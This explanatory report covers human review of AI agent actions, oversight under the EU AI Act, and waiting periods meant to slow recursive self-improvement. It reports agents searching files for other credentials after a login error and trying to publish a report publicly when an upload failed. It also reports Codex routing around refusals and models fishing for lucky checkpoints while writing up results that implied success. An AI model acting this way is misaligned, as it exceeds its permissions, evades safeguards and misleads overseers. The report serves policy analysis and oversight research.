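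Reviewing only irreversible actions could save a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and eight of them are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's 0.8%. Reviewing all 1,000 at 30 seconds each would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, more than a normal working day. Reviewing only the eight would take 40 minutes at five minutes each, ten times as long per action.

That assumes perfect sorting. Anthropic's classifier suggests what real error rates might be, although it has the slightly different task of detecting dangerous actions that the user did not authorise. Its quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocks. With both stages, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000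 actions and allows five minutes for each action that reaches the reviewer.

| Sorting method | Reversible actions reviewed | Irreversible actions missed | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sorting | 0 | 0 | 40 minutes |
| Quick first stage only | 84 | 0.5 | 7 hours 40 minutes |
| Both stages | 4 | 1.4 | 53 minutes |

Catching one more irreversible action a day would therefore take nearly seven more hours of review. If the company accepts the arrangement that takes less review time, about 340 irreversible actions will go ahead without human review in a year of 250 working days. Most of them would be harmless, since people usually want the emails and payments they ask for. The 17% figure comes from just 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

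Reviewers make mistakes too. If the sorting step misses a share *m* of the harmful actions, and reviewers stop a share *c* of those they see, then the share stopped overall is

$$(1 - m)c$$

Anthropic's testers, who saw every prompt, stopped 13.6%. With *m* at 17%, reviewing only the selected actions does better as long as *c* is above 16.4%. That should be easy to reach for someone with five minutes and only a handful of decisions a day, though the experiment did not test that arrangement. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may reject plans out of dislike rather than because of danger, but they do appear to read them.

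Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent would overwrite the project's shared history. A reviewer who can ask the user what they meant would settle this in seconds.

Reversibility can also be hard to judge from the command alone. Railway's customers found that a deletion can be recoverable through one channel and permanent through another. Sorting commands by reversibility therefore requires somebody to record beforehand which systems keep backups and for how long.

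Requiring approval for the framework's examples of irreversible actions could also bring back approval fatigue. If a customer service agent sends 500 emails a day, a person who has to approve every one will soon stop reading them. Organisations need to consider the size of the possible harm as well as irreversibility, and save human review for cases such as a message to every customer at once.

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, released in May 2026, gives more guidance on reviewer fatigue. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. Very fast responses are probably a better warning sign than a low rejection rate.

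The revised framework also describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent handles approvals in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language. That would help someone like Lemkin, who was building software without a developer and might not recognise a database command that deletes everything.

### Undo, narrower permissions and holding by default

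Human approval is less necessary when an action can be undone. Replit now offers scheduled backups of live databases, and a user must type the word "restore" before restoring one. This confirmation is sensible because restoring replaces the current data, which Replit says can be recovered only with help from its support staff.

Restoring from a backup only works if someone notices the damage before the backup expires, and it can't reverse the leak of a secret. In one case at Anthropic, an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Anthropic has designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

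Narrower permissions can prevent a harmful action without anyone having to notice it. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, whatever its instructions. Singapore's framework recommends giving agents the minimum access they need, and version 1.5 recommends building limits into the system over writing them in a prompt, especially for riskier actions.

The drawback is that someone has to set up the access each task needs, and an agent with too little access cannot finish its work and may find a way around the limit. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that got a login error and began searching files for other access tokens. The loss at PocketOS began in a similar way. Restricting an agent therefore does little good if it can find powerful credentials on the same machine.

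Holding actions by default keeps an agent from proceeding when no reviewer is available. The January version of Singapore's framework did not recommend this, but version 1.5 advises organisations to deny actions when human supervisors cannot be reached. A denial often disrupts the work only slightly. Codex found another way to continue after more than half of the refusals it received, and when Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually just has to try again.

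Waiting for approval does much more harm when an agent is repairing a system that has already failed. If a shop's website goes down at 3 a.m. and the repair needs approval, waiting until morning loses the shop a night of sales. The company can reduce the delay by putting a named person on call, as many already do for human engineers, or by approving a small set of emergency repairs in advance.

Advance approvals can turn into a general permission. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a user's approval of a shell command lasts permanently for that project or command, so the agent can run it months later without asking again. CodeBuddy reduces the risk by requiring fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious.

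Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its classifier did far better than people in the experiment. This advice makes sense if the person has a few important decisions to make and enough time for each, but makes little sense if they have already answered 50 other prompts that afternoon.

### Harm built from harmless steps

An agent can also do permanent damage through a series of actions that each look reversible. Suppose an agent is asked to save storage space. On Monday it cuts the time a company keeps its backups from 30 days to one, a setting that anyone could change back. That night the system deletes the older backups, as it should under the new setting. On Tuesday the agent runs a faulty script on the customer records, which seems safe because a backup exists. By the time staff notice the errors on Friday, every remaining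 backup contains them.

Requiring approval at irreversible steps would probably miss this, because no single action the agent proposed looked irreversible. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% has the same limitation, since it comes from actions judged one at a time. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewing agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could do part of the work there.

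Reviewing a whole session helps with some of these cases. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks what the script does. It also checks the work that one agent hands to another, because the second agent can mistake the first one's instructions for the user's. But a classifier that reads only one session would not connect Monday's change with Tuesday's script if the agent made them in separate sessions.

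Huang and Zhou recommend limiting the total damage an agent can do through actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". These limits include restrictions on file and network access, the number of requests, and spending. For example, a cap of 50 emails an hour stops a flood of messages even if each one looks fine. The right cap depends on the job, and one that is too tight will interrupt ordinary work.

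A cap would not have saved the customer records, because the agent made only two changes. An organisation could prevent that loss by treating any step that removes a way to undo things as irreversible. Shortening the life of backups, deleting old versions and switching off logs would then need a person's approval, even though each is easy to reverse at first. Such changes should be rare enough for a reviewer to read each one properly.

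## Human oversight under the EU AI Act: whether reviewers catch errors

The AI Act will soon require employers in the European Union who screen job applicants with AI to appoint someone who can override the system. These decisions usually take days, so the reviewer has time to refuse, but it is much less certain that the reviewer will notice when the system has made a mistake.

### What Article 14 requires

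Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most of these are in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Annex I adds AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

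- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, or trusting the machine too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

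Most of the Act's oversight rules put a person on the loop, meaning the system's output can take effect without anyone approving it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can get someone arrested or deported.

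Article 26 requires police who use face matching to search for a particular suspect in recorded footage to get permission from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data. The authority therefore has real power to refuse, though its refusal may come after the police have acted on the match. Police don't need permission to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts about the offence. They cannot take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match.

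The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment published that July moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. There is no record of enforcement yet, so evidence on whether human oversight works has to come from experiments and older systems.

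Regulators will also have to decide what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised their own automation bias. A company could train its staff on automation bias and keep records of the training without testing whether they catch errors. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto complain that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers, and they worry that oversight will become an empty shell.

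### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that nearly all the research contradicts the underlying assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

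Reviewers make mistakes both when they accept software's output and when they override it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were correct. American judges often override software that recommends releasing defendants before trial, typically to detain more people, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green does cite one encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

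He thinks part of the difficulty is inherent in the job, because staff have to check software that predicts better than they do. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong answers more.

Green's second criticism is that a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, when sentencing, as software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew about the software's possible errors and biases, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

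The case supports Green's point because the court could have demanded better software but instead allowed COMPAS on condition that judges kept their discretion. It is only partial evidence that a weak check is worse than none, because it does not show whether sentences became worse as a result. The AI Act is less exposed to this criticism than many of the policies Green studied. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain after suppliers have met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and risk management, so a supplier can't lawfully use a reviewer as an excuse for an inaccurate system.

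### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person, such as a reviewer, can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Her main historical example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

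Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the blame left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The accident also shows a risk in the power to override, which the AI Act treats as a safeguard. Because their instruments had misled them, the operators overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly.

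In a more recent example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for relying on it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

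Article 26 might spread the blame more fairly, because an organisation that appoints an untrained reviewer, or one without authority, itself breaks the law. But it could also make a reviewer who missed an error look more at fault than before, if the organisation can produce a training certificate and a written grant of authority.

### Experiments on people and AI together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The review includes only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

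| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, in tasks where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Working with AI usually made people more accurate, but the pair outperformed the AI alone only when the people were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people sorted photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, so adding a person made the AI's results worse.

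Some simple arithmetic shows why. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

$$(1 - a)r > as$$

Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors. The reviewer still lowers accuracy if they change more than about one in 200 of its correct answers to wrong ones. As a system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. AI has improved a lot since these experiments, so the last row of the table probably describes more tasks now.

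Results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real jobs. The comparison with people alone also showed signs of publication bias. Researchers may have published successes more often than failures, so the +0.64 could be too high. But in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is close to how many oversight policies are meant to work. Showing people an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average. This raises doubts about Article 14, which relies on overseers using such tools to interpret a system's output.

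More recent experiments suggest that reviewers may get worse with practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes his research on AI that gives people direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. People relied on this AI more over time, and when it later gave wrong answers, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The approval fatigue that Anthropic measured in its coding experiment fits the same pattern.

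Both results mean that an organisation has to test its reviewers again in the sixth month to find out whether those who passed in the first week can still pass, although neither result means that they will fail.

### Override rates in Polish job centres

From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It scored each person on 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and the main obstacle to finding work. The profile determined what help they could apply for. About a third ended up in the third profile, which in practice gave them very little help.

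Clerks could refuse the computer's choice, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. The designers meant the software to be advisory, but in many offices it effectively made the decision.

Reviewers can't have corrected more errors than the number of results they changed. If, for illustration, one profile in ten was wrong, clerks who changed one in 100 corrected at most a tenth of the errors. Nobody knows the real error rate, but there are reasons to think the clerks let many doubtful results through. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and 80% of job centres told the government it should be changed.

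The figure may also understate the clerks' influence. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks had to fit each answer about the main obstacle to work into one of 22 options, so they could have influenced the score without recording an override. He also notes that the rules made it hard to change a person's category, so some clerks who disagreed may have given up.

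*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how well caseworkers could oversee it. These factors have little to do with psychology. Telling caseworkers about automation bias, as Article 14 in effect requires, does not give them more time or a more tolerant manager.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against it in 2018, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019. This suggests that an institution can stop a system that individual reviewers, in this case the clerks, put up with. But the process took about five years, and the court objected that parliament had not decided which data the software could use, which is a separate issue from whether the profiles were right.

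### Which remedies have been tested

Requiring people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer has some of the best support. Green cites experiments in which this improved their decisions. But the reviewer has to do the whole task again, which takes up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. An organisation might require independent judgments for a random sample of cases and for the most serious ones.

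The judgment also has to be the reviewer's own. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

The Act's two-person check depends on the reviewers' independence. Suppose each reviewer would reject half of all false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together will stop 75% of false matches, since one rejection is enough to prevent action. If both trust the computer in the same way and are fooled by the same faces, the second reviewer may add nothing. "Separately verified" should therefore mean that neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Ideally, each would also pick the person out of several similar faces without knowing which one the computer chose.

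Training has had more modest results. Green reports that it reduces some kinds of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. Training with planted errors might work better, because reviewers would find out what they had missed. Airport security services similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure how well people reviewed them, but apparently no one has tested whether regular practice of this kind makes people better at overseeing AI.

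Many agencies already count overrides, but the count alone doesn't show whether reviewers are correcting errors. Polish clerks overrode too rarely to correct much, while American judges override often and frequently make things worse. Some European guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight, but Green objects that agencies should improve or stop using a system that needs constant correction. To make the count useful, agencies also need to know which overrides were right, and planted errors can provide that information.

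Some agencies require reviewers to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval for every override. Green says researchers still need to evaluate this practice. The requirement could prevent careless overrides, but it also makes overriding more work than accepting. Asking for written reasons for a random sample of acceptances would reduce that difference.

There is even less evidence on protecting people who refuse. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors shows why such protection might matter. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority and support, but does not explicitly forbid employers to punish them for using that authority. No experiment seems to have compared reviewers with and without such protection.

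Green proposes that government agencies test human oversight instead of assuming it works. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the use in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. The agency could not go ahead if no one could oversee the algorithm, or if its use would be unjust however accurate it became. Several American cities and states have already banned police from using facial recognition.

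This moves the refusal to a point where there is plenty of time and the agency can still choose not to use the system. It also has a drawback that Green tends to understate. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people with AI did considerably better than people alone, even when they did worse than the AI alone. An agency that rejects a tool because its staff cannot correct it may therefore make more mistakes without it. The staff's inability to correct a system is a good reason to ban one like Detroit's, which was nearly always wrong, but a weaker reason to ban one that is usually right.

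### The argument from rare catastrophes

Reviewers may be worth keeping even if they lower average accuracy. Most errors are minor, and preventing one disaster may outweigh adding several small errors. Chiodo and colleagues judge human involvement by safety rather than average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues consider diagnosing scans and setting bail, where a rare error can do extreme harm. They say it may be desirable to include people in these decisions if they reduce the number of such errors, even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper.

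That condition can be written as an inequality. Over some number of cases, let *k* be the number of catastrophes the AI would cause on its own, *c* the share of them that the reviewer stops, *j* the number the reviewer causes, *H* the loss from each one, and *L* the total of the reviewer's smaller mistakes, delays and wages. The reviewer is worth having if

$$(ck - j)H > L$$

Suppose that in 100,000 cases the AI would cause one catastrophe, as bad as 10,000 ordinary errors. A human reviewer lowers accuracy by one percentage point, which adds 1,000 ordinary errors, but causes no catastrophes and has no other drawbacks. The reviewer is worth having only if they have a more than 10% chance of stopping the AI's catastrophe. A reviewer who matched the overall rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, 13.6%, would be just worth having, but one who matched the testers' 5% rate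 after 50 or more prompts would do more harm than good.

The argument is valid, but it depends on how often reviewers stop catastrophes, which average accuracy does not measure. Experiments in the statistical review measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and as many as 500. A trial with 500 cases has about a 0.5% chance of including an event that happens once in 100,000 cases. These experiments therefore can't show whether reviewers stop catastrophes.

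How high *c* can be depends largely on how easy a catastrophe is to recognise. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Chiodo and colleagues point out that someone who only has to stop a process may not need to be able to do the machine's job, only to recognise an error. Both can be right about different tasks. A clerk can see that a €4 million payment to a pensioner is a mistake without knowing how to calculate pensions. A judge can't check a reoffending risk score in a similar way, because nobody yet knows what the defendant will do.

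An organisation can also reduce *L* by limiting what the reviewer may change. A reviewer who can hold the €4 million payment but cannot alter thousands of routine ones has far fewer chances to make correct answers wrong. This narrow role also carries a risk, because people who almost never need to refuse may stop checking.

*j*, the rate at which the reviewer causes catastrophes, is the hardest part to estimate. In the example, a reviewer who causes one catastrophe in every million cases has to stop more than 20% of the AI's catastrophes instead of 10%. Even a reviewer who can only refuse may do great harm, since the operators at Three Mile Island caused much of the damage by cutting back the emergency cooling water. Article 14 calls for systems to halt in a safe state, but some systems don't have one. If a reviewer halts the software that pays unemployment benefits, thousands of people may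 be unable to pay their rent.

An employer or agency that relies on the argument from rare catastrophes should test its reviewers by planting realistic catastrophic cases among ordinary ones, including some in which refusing is the dangerous choice, and repeat the test after months of routine work. If the reviewers stop too few, adding more reviewers with the same habits will not help much. An automatic limit on payments would catch a €4 million payment error more reliably than a tired reviewer. If nobody can write such a limit and no reviewer can recognise the danger, the risk of a rare catastrophe is a reason not to use the system.

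## Waiting periods before a new AI model helps build the next

People who check new AI models may have less time for each model than for the one before, whereas a clerk who checks benefit payments has about as much time for each payment this year as last year. If a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and then helps build the next one sooner still. This process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), or "full" RSI when no human takes part.

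A developer can delete a model it hasn't released, so building one is not irreversible in itself. The danger is that a model passes a hidden flaw on to its successor, and that people notice only when they no longer understand the models well enough to fix it. Nobody would then be sure which model in the series had been the last chance to reverse course.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

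The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three models better than any the public had seen, and interviewed staff about 15 times. Its main estimate, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change.

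METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In the best objection, which she also reports, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence.

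Outsiders can't judge that reply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

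Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already reached it, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. In November, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, basing this on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

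Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found only a doubling for the company. Both figures could be right if writing code faster doesn't shorten the time experiments take to run, but staff may also overrate their tools.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, estimates that its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

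The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) points out that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks people chose to delegate. It also reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of an index that combines many tests, compared with an estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 by the research group Epoch AI. That is only 17% faster, although the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. So Anthropic's doubling may not describe the whole industry. METR itself says that Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals.

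### What the models could not do

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI report from October 2026, describes a test of whether a model could invent a training method by itself. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They had to match the gains from a recent method, designed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

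Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Their write-ups implied success, so researchers had to check every result. Newer models whose training data probably covered the human method did better but still did not match it.

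*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test, which a Princeton-based team ran on two unpublished research questions. The team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

These failures are good evidence that full RSI had not arrived, but they don't contradict METR's finding. The speed-up METR found came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, and an assistant can save a researcher weeks even if it can't finish a project alone. The human share may also be shrinking, since Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

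### The proposed wait

Amodei called for a slower race in September and followed on 30 November with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. One of his five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

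The speed limit would be a fixed waiting period during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a "qualified agency" extend that substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the cycle of models improving models from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next.

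Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately helping build its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

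With a waiting period, nobody has to decide which research tasks are too important for AI. Companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data, and it would be hard to say exactly where such help becomes dangerous. An inspector only has to check which model did the work and when its training ended. But the rule must still specify which new models it covers. A developer that trained several slightly better models might argue that none of them advanced the frontier enough to need a wait.

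Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, which makes sense because a new model may be the best available tool for finding its own faults. But safety work is hard to separate from capability work. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning can make the model safer and also show researchers how to make it more capable. Amodei has also warned that people may be unable to trust an AI's work on alignment, the effort to give AI the aims its developers intend, and this concern clearly applies when a flawed model studies its own flaws.

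### What six waits would add

Suppose the first generation takes 120 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Six generations then take

$$120\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{32}\right) \approx 236 \text{ days}$$

The sixth takes less than four days. If all work on the next model stops during each wait, six waits add 84 days at 14 days each, or 360 to 540 days at 60 to 90. (The last wait delays the sixth model's use in research, not its completion.)

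The true delay would probably be smaller, because the developer's older models keep working. In this example, each new model doubles the speed of research, so each generation takes half as long as the one before. While the first model waits, its predecessor continues work on the second at the old speed. In 14 days it does what the new model would have done in seven, so the wait adds seven days instead of 14. The table repeats this calculation for all six generations and assumes that a developer always uses the best model that has finished its wait.

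| Length of each wait | Days until the sixth model may start research, if work stops during waits | The same, if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 236 |
| 14 days | 320 | 282 |
| 60 days | 596 | 405 |
| 90 days | 776 | 473 |

Older models would cut the total delay from 84 days to 46 with six 14-day waits, and from 360 days to 169 with six 60-day waits. With 60-day waits, the developer would finish the fourth model 30 days before the third could start research, and by day 345 three new models would be waiting at once. Each model would still get its full 60 days, but the people checking them would have to divide their time. A law could prevent this by barring a developer from training a new frontier model until the previous one had finished its wait, but this would lengthen the delay.

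Something like this could happen at Anthropic's present pace. The three internal models that METR examined finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If the second had been held for 90 days, the third would almost certainly have been ready before the wait ended. But the models may not be three full generations, and METR did not find that each had built the next.

Developers could save more time by having people prepare experiments during the wait, so that the new model starts with a long list of work. But a new model may do something its predecessor can't do at any speed, and the old one would then be a poorer substitute than assumed in the table.

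The halving is also only an assumption. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, an older analysis, lists things that might prevent it, including diminishing returns to research, expensive experiments and the need to retrain each model from scratch, but considers none decisive. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said its understanding had changed several times as it got more information. If every generation took 120 days, six would take 720, and 14-day waits would add at most 12%. People would also need the waits much less, because they would have four months with each model anyway.

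### Too short, or too costly

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is close to nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations, so the waits total the same 84 days. He considers it optimistic to assume that it would take as many as six generations and that nothing progresses during the waits. He had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

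His total is fair, but the timing of the extra days also matters. In the example without waits, the fourth, fifth and sixth models arrive within 26 days of the third. With 14-day waits and no work during them, that becomes 68 days, a much larger proportional gain when people would be most short of time. If older models keep working during the waits, it becomes 44 days. Häggström could answer that six weeks is still far too little time to understand three models, each more capable than any before it, and he would probably be right.

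The opposite criticism is that a legal wait would let a competitor take the lead. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to the plan, sarcastically predicts that China will adopt a speed limit too. It also quotes a post that contrasts Google's progress with Amodei's request that the government stop RSI. The point about Google applies to Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, but not to an American law, which would also bind Google.

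The point about China is harder to answer. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the example, six 60-day waits add a delay of about five and a half months even with older models at work, and six 90-day waits add nearly eight. A law that bound only American companies could use up a six-month lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as limits on chip exports, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may justify the first few waits, but it is less convincing for the later ones, when the lead is smaller and the models are more dangerous.

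An agreement with China would deal with this more directly. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on treaties covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Verifying a waiting period would be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors would need trustworthy records of which model had worked on which research, and a developer could run a forbidden model on undeclared computers.

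Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. An agency that can only lengthen a wait has less power than he suggests, because it can't order anyone to deploy a dangerous model. But it could hold up one company's model longer than another's for bad reasons. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting developers appeal while their models stay on hold.

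### What people could learn in the time

A waiting period is useful only if people do something with it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, though it covered the whole company's research rather than the safety of one model. The Princeton team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs of its two runs. OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand what the unauthorised traffic in their tests meant.

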